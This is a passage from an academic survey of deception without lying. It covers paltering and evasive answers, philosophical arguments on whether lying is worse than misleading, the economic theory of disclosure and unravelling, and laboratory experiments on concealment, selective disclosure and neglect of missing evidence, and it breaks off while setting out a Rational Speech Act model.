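A speaker who wants to hide something without lying can also give an uninformative answer. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, asked when people prefer this to misleading. They first gave 96 psychology students seven scenarios. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife, who knows of his past gambling problems, asks whether he gambled. He could tell her everything, mislead her by saying that he won $2,000 at poker, give the uninformative answer that a lot of people were gambling, or deny that he gambled. Across the scenarios, the students told the truth 37% of the time, misled 37%, gave an uninformative answer 15% and lied 10%.

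The poker answer hides that he lost, but it has the drawback of admitting that he gambled. A palter usually reveals some of the truth in this way, which a suspicious listener can use to infer more. An evasive answer reveals nothing about the facts, but it so plainly fails to answer the question that it may show the speaker has something to hide. On this account, speakers should palter when the listener trusts them and the palter would reveal little of the truth, and should be vague otherwise.

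Ransom and colleagues tested this with a game in which a pirate tries to keep an explorer from finding treasure. Both see four maps, each marking a different region, and only the pirate knows which is genuine. The pirate has to reveal a few spots where treasure really is buried. Participants played the pirate and chose among three hints:

- a helpful hint, which ruled out every map but the genuine one;
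- an uninformative hint, which fitted all four maps and resembled none in particular;
- a misleading hint, which looked very like one of the false maps, but in some rounds also ruled out one or two of the others.

An explorer who ignored the pirate's motives and just crossed out the maps that a hint excluded would start with a one in four chance of picking the genuine map. A misleading hint would raise this to one in three if it excluded one map, and to one in two if it excluded two. The 120 students in the first experiment responded to this increase. The more maps the misleading hint excluded, the less often they chose it, and most who abandoned it switched to the uninformative hint.

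The students did not respond to suspicion. They knew that the explorer was receiving a hint from a random member of a six-person crew, and knew how many of the six were deceivers, but their choices were much the same whether there was one deceiver or five. The researchers suspected that this was too subtle, so in a second experiment they stated outright whether the explorer believed that the hint came from a teammate or from an opponent. The 76 participants whose data they analysed chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer was expecting a teammate. (The statistical tests in both experiments counted every choice separately, although each participant made many, and so probably overstate how certain the results are.)

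In the game, unlike in the scenarios, speakers chose the uninformative option most often overall. Ransom and colleagues attribute this to the disadvantage of ruling out even one map in four. Speakers may also have chosen it because an uninformative hint is normal in a game, whereas a husband who answers a question about gambling by talking about dinner is obviously dodging it.

Their model of the sender uses one formula:

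probability of sending a hint ∝ (receiver's resulting belief in the truth)^α

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and α represents the sender's goal. α is positive if the sender wants to reveal the truth, negative if the sender wants to hide it, and zero if the sender picks hints at random. Suppose there are two hints, and the receiver would give the truth a probability of 80% after the first and 20% after the second. A helpful sender with α = 1 picks the first hint 80% of the time. For a hostile sender with α = −1, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the sender picks the first hint 20% of the time.

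The receiver uses the hint to infer both the truth and the sender's goal. A trusting receiver assumes the sender is either helpful or careless. When a hint closely matches one map, it seems too neat to come from a careless sender, so this receiver concludes that the sender is helpful and becomes more confident in the wrong map. This is why palters work best on people who already trust the speaker. A receiver who is sure that the sender is hostile will not make this mistake, and the model's sender then prefers to be uninformative. A listener who shows suspicion may therefore hear fewer palters, but will also lose the bit of truth each would have contained.

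### Deniability

A palterer who is found out can point to the exact words and claim that people misunderstood, as Clinton could. Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, notes that a palterer can also plead ignorance. Suppose a speaker knows that Peter has done all his homework exercises but, when asked whether he has finished, answers that "he has done some exercises". The speaker can later claim to have been no more precise because they didn't know whether Peter had finished.

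Some indirect ways of conveying a falsehood do not allow these excuses. In another of Reboul's examples, someone agrees that John would make a good branch manager, "especially now that he has stopped drinking". The speaker takes for granted that John used to drink. If he never did, the speaker can hardly claim not to have meant it. Not every palter allows every excuse, either. The owner of the unreliable car can say that it did start in the cold, but cannot claim not to have known about two breakdowns that needed a mechanic.

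Reboul argues that speakers who commit themselves firmly to a claim persuade people more easily, but suffer more if the claim turns out to be deceptive. If that is right, a palter should persuade a little less well than a lie and harm the speaker less if discovered. The land sale offers only weak support, since palters there persuaded almost as many sellers as lies did and damaged trust almost as much. But it was a poor test of deniability, because the sellers learned the truth from an envelope and the buyers had no chance to make excuses. Rogers and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether saying "my statements were true" helps a speaker who is caught.

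Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, doubts that deniability separates palters from lies as sharply as people suppose. In Berstler's example, Judith's brother Quentin asks what she thinks of his cake. It is disgusting, but she replies, "This is the best dessert I've had all week." The only other dessert she has eaten that week was a burnt failure. If Quentin later accuses her of deceiving him, she can insist that she never meant to praise the cake. He will not believe her, because it was obvious what she meant, but her denial will sound better than it would have if she had said "It's delicious." A liar can also make feeble excuses, such as telling Quentin that he misheard.

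### Whether the listener shares the blame

Judith misled her brother because she thought that lying to him would be worse. Most philosophers who have written about the question agree with her, but they disagree about why. One explanation, which they usually trace to Kant, makes the listener partly responsible. It has three premises:

1. To believe a lie, a listener need only take the speaker's word. To believe a false implicature, the listener must also draw an inference.
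2. People are responsible for the inferences they draw.
3. A deceiver does less wrong if the victim is partly responsible for the false belief.

Alasdair MacIntyre and Elizabeth Fricker have defended versions of this argument. In a passage that Berstler quotes, Fricker writes that the extra inference is, "as it were, up to" the listener.

There is a reply to each premise. Berstler answers the first by pointing out that understanding a lie also takes inference. If Judith had said "Your cake tastes good", Quentin would still have had to work out whose cake she meant. A misleading remark takes more inference, but it is hard to see why the amount should matter. If someone hides a false message to a friend in a word-search puzzle, the friend has to work harder to read it than if it were written plainly, but is no more to blame for believing it.

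The second premise is wrong about the listener's error. Quentin correctly inferred that Judith meant to praise the cake, and his error was to believe her, just as the victim of a lie believes the liar. *Liar!* (Webber, 2013) reports a further point from Jonathan Adler and Jennifer Saul, that the inference isn't really optional because people in a conversation are obliged to assume that the others are cooperating. This argument works well for a brother asking about his cake, but less well for the negotiations and courtrooms that Grice's critics have in mind.

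Berstler challenges the third premise with an imagined case. Pam runs a dangerous building site and covers it in warning signs because she knows that Gertrude, who is contrary, will see them and walk in. Gertrude walks in and breaks her leg. She is responsible for ignoring the signs, but Pam is no less guilty, since she was counting on it. A palterer likewise counts on the listener's inference. The argument from shared responsibility suits people who mislead by accident, like the nurse who happens to mention a patient who improved, better than it suits palterers.

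### Whether assertions deserve special protection

Other philosophers, including Adler, hold that people owe one another more truthfulness in what they assert than in what they suggest. Berstler objects that this restates the puzzle without explaining why assertions should carry the stricter duty.

Webber argues that society has good reason to condemn lying more strongly than misleading, because it needs people whose plain statements it can trust. Relying on an implicature means trusting the speaker to cooperate, which normally includes asserting only what he or she believes. A speaker caught lying therefore loses credibility in both assertions and implicatures, while one caught misleading loses it only in implicatures and is still useful, because listeners can ask a plain question and rely on the answer. In a television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home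 Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes. Howard kept talking but never said "no". Viewers could see that he was being evasive, but also that he would go to some lengths to avoid stating a falsehood.

Berstler replies that a language community is so large that it rarely suffers when one member loses credibility. The loss would matter on a desert island with three people, and might matter if the liar were the only witness to something important, but most liars know nothing that others could not learn elsewhere.

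Webber's argument also depends on how people react to lying and misleading. Wiegmann and Engelmann, in *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, gave 761 participants ten pairs of cases that differed only in whether the speaker lied or misled. On the whole, participants judged the two to be morally on a par, with roughly the same consequences for future trust. Sellers in the land sale reacted similarly. This counts against Webber if people are right to react this way, but the land sale, at least, measured only overall trust in the buyer. It did not test whether sellers would believe a known palterer's direct answer to a yes-or-no question, which is the kind of trust Webber expects to survive. That kind of trust matters more to a listener, because someone who misleads but never lies is still a source of true statements.

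Berstler's own explanation is that lying is unfair. The argument runs as follows:

1. Words keep their meanings because speakers follow a convention, which the philosopher David Lewis called truthfulness: they assert a sentence only if they believe what it conventionally means.
2. Everyone who uses the language benefits from this convention, at a small cost to each.
3. Anyone who benefits from a just and voluntary cooperative practice owes it to the other participants to follow its rules.
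4. A liar breaks the rule of truthfulness, but a misleader does not.
5. Lying and misleading do not differ morally in any other way.

If all this is true, then other things being equal, there is always one more reason not to lie than not to mislead. The third premise is easiest to see in a university department whose members take turns bringing snacks to a weekly tea. Someone who always eats but never brings anything wrongs the others, even though the tea will carry on. Similarly, a single lie does not damage English, but the liar takes advantage of everyone else's restraint. Judith's remark breaks no such rule, because no convention links "the best dessert I've had all week" to "delicious". The same words could have been an insult if Quentin had known about the burnt dessert.

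A critic might say that people don't use language voluntarily. Berstler answers that a person could stop speaking and stop interpreting what others say, and that the only reason hardly anyone does is that language is so valuable. This stretches "voluntary" a long way, but many philosophers would say that people can owe a fair share towards public goods they cannot avoid using, such as clean air.

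In *Lying, Misleading and Fairness*, Viebahn disputes the last two premises. Suppose someone who believes that a nuclear reactor is safe says, "The nuclear reactor is a tinderbox." Arguably this is a lie, but the sentence does not conventionally mean that the reactor is likely to fail, so the speaker has not broken the convention that Berstler describes. If people can lie in metaphors, some lies are not unfair in this way. Against the fifth premise, Viebahn argues that liars and misleaders can also differ in how far they commit themselves to the falsehood, and that this can matter morally. The fairness account also oddly implies that Judith wronged every English speaker as much as she wronged Quentin. Many people with whom Viebahn has discussed such cases think that a lie wrongs the person who hears it.

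### Whether misleading is as bad, or worse

Saul and Bernard Williams are among the philosophers who think paltering only seems less wrong than lying. In an example adapted from Saul, Frank has a fatal peanut allergy and asks his partner Miranda whether a dessert is safe. She has cooked it in peanut oil to kill him, and replies, "There aren't any peanuts in it." It would be strange to think better of Miranda because she chose a true statement over a lie.

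Berstler agrees that it seems to make no difference here, but argues that this is because unfairness is a minor wrong and murder a serious one, and the serious wrong makes the minor one hard to notice. Viebahn answers with cases in which nobody's life is at stake. In one, from the philosopher Holger Baumann, a woman hiding an affair chooses a misleading remark over a lie, which does not seem to make her behaviour any better. In another, John, an amateur cook who wants praise more than an honest opinion, has put too much salt in the soup. His wife could tell him that it was delicious, or she could say truthfully that her mother used to make the same soup at Christmas and that she loved it. Viebahn thinks the true remark is the worse choice, perhaps because it might make John suspicious and so expose the deception.

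Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, argues that misleading is generally worse than lying, and that "one had better lie" unless there is a compelling moral reason to mislead. On this account, listeners have obligations to a speaker who seems to be cooperating, both to accept what the speaker asserts and to work out what the speaker means beyond it. A misleader abuses a greater trust than a liar by exploiting listeners' willingness to do both, rather than only their willingness to accept assertions.

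Berstler replies that the victim of a lie also relies on the speaker's cooperation. Quentin could understand "It's delicious" without assuming that Judith was cooperating, but he would need something like that assumption to believe it. Liars and misleaders would then be abusing the same trust. This reply is persuasive where the listener believes the speaker for the same reasons in either case. It is a weaker answer to Rees's point that a misleader makes the listener contribute more to the deception. Webber (2023) accepts that liars and misleaders may have the same intentions and get the same results, but still holds that people who think they need to deceive should prefer misleading to lying.

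The survey of 761 people gives reason to doubt that most people feel a difference between lying and misleading, which many of these arguments assume. Some people may also define lying differently from philosophers. In *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer showed 400 participants fourteen stories in which speakers implied something without saying it. They found evidence that the everyday concept of lying is broader than the traditional definition, which excludes deceptive implicatures. Newer work on negotiations has added little about palters. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, accepted by a journal in November 2025, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska asked 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about lies told before a contract. Participants were generally more willing to call a lie immoral than to say that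 the deceived party should be able to cancel the contract because of it.

Leth (2022) points out in *Lying and Misleading in Context* that opinion surveys cannot settle whether the distinction between lying and misleading is justified. That depends on whether there are good reasons for drawing it, and Leth finds no conceptual, empirical or moral ones. But surveys help show what speakers risk. A negotiator who palters, believing it is less wrong than lying, may be right about the ethics and still lose as much trust as a liar when the other side finds out.

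## What silence reveals: the economic theory of disclosure and its tests

The investors who sued Macquarie argued that a company's silence can be informative, because people know what it is required to report. Economists had worked out a stronger version decades earlier. In papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can prove how good their products are, and buyers assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof, then every seller except the worst will disclose, a result economists call unravelling.

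### The argument in five steps

Suppose a product can be worth $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5, and each value is equally common. Sellers know what their products are worth and can either prove it or say nothing. Buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth.

1. Suppose that no seller discloses. The average product is worth $3, so buyers pay $3. Sellers with products worth $4 or $5 can earn more by proving it, and they do.
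2. The silent sellers now have products worth $1, $2 or $3. Buyers who realise this pay $2 for a silent seller's product, so the sellers of $3 products disclose too.
3. Buyers now pay $1.50 for silence, and the sellers of $2 products disclose.
4. Only the $1 products are left, and buyers pay $1 for them. Their sellers earn the same whether they disclose or not.
5. Nobody can now gain by changing course. Buyers who assume the worst about silence are right, and any better seller who went quiet would lose money.

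No other outcome is stable. In any group of silent sellers whose products differ in quality, the best product is worth more than the group's average, so its seller gains by disclosing its quality.

If this worked in practice, governments would rarely need to force companies to disclose anything. They could just make disclosure cheap and claims easy to check, as some cities do by sending restaurants hygiene scorecards that the restaurants may post on their doors. But *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) notes that many restaurants did not post their grades until they had to, and that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

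### Where the argument can fail

The argument has six premises:

- buyers can check whatever a seller discloses;
- they know that the seller has evidence;
- disclosure costs the seller nothing;
- buyers know what the seller wants them to believe;
- they draw the right conclusion from silence;
- the seller has room to show all the evidence.

Without the first premise, a seller of a $1 product could claim that it was worth $5. The other premises can fail even when every statement is true. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) credits the case of uncertain evidence to Ronald Dye, among others. Suppose that five of every ten sellers have never had their product tested and cannot prove this, while the other five have test results, one for each value from $1 to $5. If the tested sellers of the $1 and $2 products keep quiet along with the five untested sellers, whose products are worth $3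 on average, the seven silent sellers' products are worth $18 in total, or about $2.57 each. The two tested sellers therefore gain by staying silent, while the tested seller of the $3 product still prefers to disclose.

Robert Verrecchia and others studied what happens when disclosure is costly. Suppose that proof costs $1.25. If only the sellers of $4 and $5 products disclose, buyers pay $2 for a product whose seller stays silent. The seller of a $3 product would have only $1.75 left after paying for proof, so that seller does better by staying silent. Buyers make no systematic mistake in either example. Here, the $2 they pay matches the average value of the undisclosed products, but they can no longer tell a mediocre product from a bad one.

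A listener who does not know what the speaker wants cannot tell which conclusion would be worst for the speaker. For instance, if a newspaper leaves out an opinion poll, a reader can infer that the poll was bad for the paper's favoured candidate only if they know who that candidate is. Sellers may also think beyond a single sale. As Jin and colleagues explain, a seller may avoid testing a product to avoid demands for the results, or may hold back good news because disclosing it now would make later silence harder to explain.

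These complications make it hard to learn from real markets whether buyers understand silence. A restaurant that hides its grade may be counting on naive customers or may have some other reason for hiding it. Laboratory experiments can remove the other reasons.

### How people respond to silence

Jin and colleagues had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play a version of the five-product game for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a sender, who could report it or skip. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer they came, while senders earned more for higher guesses whatever the number was. The sender earned 110 points for a guess of 5 and about 57 for a guess of 3, but lost about 29 for a guess of 1. Everyone knew these rules, and new random pairs formed every round.

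Some participants kept one role throughout, while others switched at random. In one version, the participants learned the true number after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often senders disclosed a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| … a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| … a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| … a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| … a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
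| Average undisclosed number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average undisclosed number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

The market unravelled most of the way, but stopped at 2. Senders with a 2 had no reason to disclose it, because receivers typically guessed above 2 after silence. Many silent senders were hiding a 2 or a 3, so the right guess was higher than the 1 predicted by the theory, but receivers guessed too high even for the senders they faced.

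Only receivers made this mistake. In the fixed-role version, senders estimated that the average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers estimated that senders disclosed a 2 only 27% of the time, when the true figure was 42%, so they took silence as a weaker sign of a low number than it was. People who played both roles showed the same asymmetry, which suggests that it is easier to hide bad news than to notice that someone else is hiding it.

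Carelessness does not seem to explain the wrong guesses after silence. When one extra decision carried ten times the usual stakes, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. Some also guessed wrongly when they could see the number, out of confusion or perhaps generosity to the sender, but these errors were too rare to account for the guesses after silence.

Learning the true number helped receivers. The two versions with changing roles differed only in whether participants got this feedback, and by the last 15 rounds the receivers who got it had almost stopped overestimating. After round 45, participants in both versions saw how often senders in their session had reported each number, but their guesses did not improve in five further rounds.

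### Hiding one flaw out of two

A blank screen may be easy to misread because there is nothing to compare it with. If a firm sells in Boston and New York but tells investors only about New York, they would probably wonder what happened in Boston. Farina and Leccese, who use this example, tested whether this contrast makes people more suspicious. They ran the number game with 120 students for 50 rounds, without feedback. Half of the students played with one number. For the other half, each sender had two numbers and could disclose both, one or neither.

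Senders with two numbers disclosed more bad news, revealing 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17% for senders with one number. In more than a third of rounds they disclosed only one number, almost always hiding the lower one or one of an equal pair. They expected receivers to infer that a hidden number was low, predicting an average guess of 1.75 when they disclosed the other number and 1.97 when they hid both.

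Receivers did not see through the selective disclosure. Their average guess for an undisclosed number was 2.25 in the one-number game and 2.58 in the two-number game, although the true average was below 2 in both. They guessed about the same whether the sender had hidden one number or two. Senders disclosed more bad news than they needed to because they expected more scepticism than receivers showed.

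This result suggests that listeners may not catch a palter by noticing what it leaves out. The car owner who mentions only the cold start is also disclosing one attribute and hiding another. But the experiment had only 30 receivers in each version, and they never found out when they were wrong.

### Concealment and selection

A sender with a single number to report can only conceal, which means showing less than the rules allow. Most speakers can also select, which means choosing what to show when there isn't room for everything. For example, a newspaper has more stories than it can print, and a lawyer has more documents than a jury will read.

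The three-patients example shows why selection is harder to detect. If the speaker could show all three records, a listener who knew there were three would assume that any missing record was a failure, so the speaker would gain nothing by leaving one out. But in the example, the speaker is allowed to show only one. Two records will be missing whatever the speaker's motives, so their absence is no reason for suspicion.

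Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, built an experiment to compare the two. A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn contains balls marked A, B, C or D, in these proportions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender sees the urn's colour and several balls drawn from it, and may show some of them to a receiver. The receiver then states how likely it is that the urn is red. The sender earns more when this stated probability is higher, and the receiver earns more, on average, for an accurate answer. The sender will therefore show the balls that most suggest a red urn, and a receiver who understands this must consider how easily the sender could have drawn them from an urn of each colour.

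The table below gives the chance that a sender has enough As to show nothing else.

| What the sender shows | Red urn | Yellow urn |
|---|---|---|
| The only ball drawn | 45% | 10% |
| The best of 10 | 99.7% | 65% |
| The best of 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% |
| All three balls drawn | 9% | 0.1% |
| The best three of 10 | 90% | 7% |
| The best three of 50 | Almost 100% | 89% |

A single A drawn at random favours the red urn by a likelihood ratio of 4.5:1, which raises the probability of the red urn from 50% to 82%. If the A is instead the best of ten balls, it raises the probability only to about 60%, and if it is the best of 50, it barely changes the probability.

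Selection also makes weak evidence count more heavily against the sender. A randomly drawn B slightly favours the red urn, by 25 to 20. But if a sender's best ball out of ten is a B, the odds are more than 100 to 1 that the urn is yellow, because a red urn would nearly always have supplied an A. Farina and colleagues call this the revelation effect, and contrast it with the imitation effect, in which a sender with the bad urn can more easily look like a sender with the good one.

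Either effect can be stronger. Three balls drawn at random are seldom all As, even from the red urn, so receivers often see a mixed message. With ten balls to choose from, a sender can usually show three As if the urn is red but not if it is yellow, so the best three of ten are more informative than three at random. With 50 balls, almost any sender can show three As, so receivers learn little from seeing them.

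### When the best result is better evidence than a random one

*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives a general rule for when a listener is better off seeing the highest results from a larger sample than the same number of results drawn at random.

Suppose a researcher gives a drug to ten patients and reports only the largest fall in blood pressure. Each patient's fall is the drug's true effect plus some chance variation. The largest fall overstates the effect, but a regulator who knows there were ten patients can subtract the expected overstatement. The corrected estimate is still uncertain because the largest fall would vary from one such trial to the next. How much it varies depends on the shape of the chance variation, as the following calculations for three standard distributions show. The results are in units of the standard deviation of a single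 patient's result.

| Chance variation | Average by which the best of ten exceeds a random result | Standard deviation of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| Gumbel | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 1.24 |

Under the bell-shaped normal distribution, very high results become rare so quickly that the best of ten nearly always falls within a narrow range, which makes it a better guide to the drug's effect than one patient picked at random. The exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, so the best of ten is sometimes a freak result and is a worse guide. Under the Gumbel distribution, the two are equally good guides, because choosing the best of ten shifts the whole distribution of results up by a fixed amount, which the regulator can subtract, and changes nothing else.

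For a single reported result, the exact condition concerns *F*(*x*), the probability that the chance variation is at most *x*. A larger pool to choose from always makes the best result more informative if the curve log(−log *F*(*x*)) bends downwards, and always makes it less informative if the curve bends upwards. The curve is a straight line for the Gumbel distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar but stricter condition for reports of several results.

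Their finding compares only one chosen result with one random result, and a regulator who saw all ten would do at least as well as with either. It also concerns blood pressure, which has no top grade. The balls in the urns do have one, as does a patient's record that says only "improved" or "not improved". In those cases, once the pool is large enough, almost every sender can show the top grade and the evidence becomes worthless. Di Tillio and Ottaviani, in *Persuasion bias in science*, used a simpler binary model of a clinical trial and found that the effect also depended on the kind of manipulation. When accepting a treatment was costly enough, an evaluator was worse off if the researcher reported outcomes selectively, but better off if the researcher chose whom to treat based on how patients were expected to fare without treatment.

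The regulator also has to know how many patients there were. Di Tillio and colleagues show that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected result can still be better than a random one. They also find cases in which selection helps an evaluator who doesn't know it is happening. An evaluator strongly inclined to reject new drugs will approve more of them after seeing inflated results, and the benefit of approving more good drugs can outweigh the harm of approving more bad ones.

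### Selection in the laboratory

Farina and colleagues ran their urn game with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Each student played 30 rounds of one version, with full feedback after every round, and the researchers analysed the last 15. In some versions the sender could show up to one ball, and in others up to three. The pool held 10 balls, 50 balls, or no more than the sender could show.

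When senders could have shown every ball, they showed only about two-thirds of them, fewer than the theory predicts. But when they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed 95–100% of the number allowed, and chose good ones. The average message in the one-ball game rose from 2.3 when senders had only one ball to 3.6 when they had ten, on a scale from 4 for an A to 1 for a D or a missing ball.

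Not every sender exploited this freedom. In the version with three balls out of 50, the researchers classified 17% of senders as "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed their worst when it was yellow. They earned 51 points a round, while senders who played close to the theory earned 65. The deception-averse senders could not have lied, because the balls were real, so they were avoiding deception in roughly Sobel's sense.

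The researchers measured how informative the communication was by the correlation between receivers' answers and the urn's colour. It would be 1 if receivers always identified the urn with certainty, and 0 if the two were unrelated. The middle row of each group below shows what ideal receivers could have achieved with the messages senders actually sent.

| | No larger pool | Pool of 10 | Pool of 50 |
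|---|---|---|---|
| **One ball shown** | | | |
| Theory | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Ideal receivers, actual senders | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Actual receivers | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| **Up to three balls shown** | | | |
| Theory | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Ideal receivers, actual senders | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Actual receivers | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

With a pool of 50, senders revealed much more than the theory predicts, largely because of the minority who were averse to deception. When senders could show up to three balls, their messages were more informative with a pool of ten than with a pool of three, as the theory predicts, but receivers gained little from the difference. The receivers' figure rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, which could be due to chance.

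Receivers took account of the sender's choice of ball, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they put the probability of the red urn at 82% on average when it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. If every sender had shown the best ball, the right answer in the second case would have been about 50%. The deception-averse senders made a somewhat higher answer reasonable, but receivers were still about 10 percentage points too optimistic given how senders behaved.

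Receivers made errors of similar size when senders concealed information. When senders could have shown everything but showed nothing, receivers overestimated the probability of red by 10 points in the one-ball game and 15 in the three-ball game. They did much better with complete, unselected messages. Farina and colleagues conclude that selection is often the more serious problem because selected messages are so much more common, not because each one misleads people more. In the games without a larger pool, receivers saw an empty message in only about a fifth of rounds, whereas nearly every message from a larger pool was selected.

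The experiment contains an exception to this conclusion. When senders could show three balls out of ten, receivers' average error was about 5 points, no larger than when senders had only three balls. Outside the laboratory, too, the damage from selection will depend on how much more evidence senders have than they can show.

Rules against concealment do not prevent selective disclosure. A sender who already planned to show the best three of 50 balls can still do so under a rule that requires showing exactly three. Concealment was the problem in the one-ball game, but when the researchers simulated compulsory disclosure there, the correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.34, partly because the rule would also stop deception-averse senders from withholding misleadingly good balls.

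### Why people overlook what they cannot see

People might fail to correct for selection because the correction is difficult, or because they never think about the missing evidence. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports experiments designed to find out which. The evidence came from a computer, so participants did not have to guess a human sender's motives. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others only when needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it beforehand. The set-up resembles a news feed that favours stories its reader already agrees with.

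In one task, participants first saw 150, and nearly all guessed "above". The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110, and held back 50 and 90. The four visible numbers average 130. But a participant who remembered the rule could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so were probably about 70 each. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. The median answer was 120. A control group, who saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number, gave a median answer of 110.

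Enke scored each answer from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. Across eight tasks, the 74 people who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher on average than the 40 in the control group. But only about half of the participants who saw selected numbers, in this and two similar versions, followed a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or did not correct at all. In Jin and colleagues' number game, most receivers' guesses also fitted either complete naivety about silence or none. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of sophisticated and naive receivers would explain the errors in the urn game too. A speaker may therefore face some listeners who discount properly and others who do not discount at all, rather than an audience that is uniformly a little too trusting.

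Three further experiments suggest that the naive participants were not thinking about the missing numbers:

- When the computer held back numbers *at random*, the best estimate for each missing number was simply 100. People ignored the missing numbers about as often as before, although there was no longer any selection to correct for.
- When the visible numbers were easier to average, people neglected the missing ones less, even though working out what was missing was exactly as hard.
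- When the instructions and the screen included a hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown, the average score fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

The hint worked better than experience. Another group completed six practice tasks and learned the true average after each pair, but then showed as much neglect as people with no practice. Feedback did help in the number game, and one likely reason is that a receiver who had guessed 3 after silence could see at once that the hidden number was 1, and had many chances to learn from this. A participant in Enke's experiment learned only that an estimate was too high. Even a perfect reasoner could not know the missing numbers exactly, so an estimate could be too high for reasons other than neglect.

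### What the games leave out

In all of these experiments, the instructions told listeners how much evidence existed and the rules for showing it. A doctor reading a sponsor's announcement seldom knows how many trials the company ran or how many outcomes it measured. Farina and colleagues fixed the size of the evidence pool to separate selection neglect from mistaken beliefs about how much evidence there was. They also show that, in a simple version of their model, the main predictions still hold when the receiver does not know the pool's size. But the experiments cannot show how well people estimate that size. Enke likewise made correcting for selection fairly easy on purpose, and expects it to be much harder in real life.

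Silence was also unusually easy to notice and interpret in the number game, where a blank message could mean only that the sender had chosen not to report. Silence in conversation is often more ambiguous, as it was with the car owner, and someone reading a long company report may not notice that a topic is missing. On the other hand, receivers in these games could not protect themselves as people ordinarily do, by asking a question, looking for evidence elsewhere, consulting a rival sender or refusing to deal again with someone who had misled them.

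Outside the laboratory, feedback varies with the product. As Jin and colleagues note, people who buy the same cereal every week soon find out whether it stays crunchy, but they may never learn how much fat was in a salad dressing or how clean a restaurant's kitchen was. Buyers of houses and cars get few chances to learn because they buy rarely. The participants who learned to distrust silence had up to 45 rounds of immediate feedback, which hardly any real market provides.

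The messages were numbers and letters, with no wording to interpret, so a sender who showed an A could not also imply that the other balls were similar, as a sponsor does by announcing that "some patients improved". The instructions for the human games stated that the sender wanted a high guess. Receivers therefore never had to work out whether the sender was trying to inform or persuade them, but many were still too trusting.

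## A Bayesian model of credulous and vigilant listeners

How much the receivers in these games should have believed depends on how a speaker with an agenda chooses what to show. Fang and colleagues modelled this choice for speakers who never say anything false, and compared two kinds of listener. Credulous listeners, who assume that the speaker wants to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners, who allow for an agenda, took longer but came closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuading them. They were protected by reasoning about the other true things the speaker could have said.

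Fang and colleagues published these findings in a one-page conference abstract without equations. The equations below come from a closely related model that Hawkins also worked on. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) introduced this model to explain why a weak argument for a claim can make people believe the claim less. The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, which the earlier blue square example also came from, and has three layers: a literal listener, a speaker who reasons about that listener, and a second listener who reasons about the speaker.

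### The literal listener

The literal listener takes statements at face value:

L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) × P(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible state of the world, and *u* is what the speaker says or shows. P(*w*) is the listener's probability for *w* before *u*. The term in double brackets is 1 if *u* is true in state *w* and 0 otherwise. L₀(*w* | *u*) is the listener's probability for *w* after *u*, and the subscript 0 means that the listener does not reason about the speaker. The listener rules out every state in which *u* is false, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

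Suppose the speaker in the three-patients example shows that patient A improved. There are eight possible patterns of results, and the literal listener rules out the four in which A did not improve, without considering why the speaker showed A's record rather than B's. The remaining four patterns give the same probabilities as a record drawn at random would, 75% that the drug is good and 13/16, or about 81%, that most of the patients improved.

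### The informative speaker

The speaker in the second layer chooses what to say by predicting how the literal listener will respond:

S(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(α × U(*u*; *w*))

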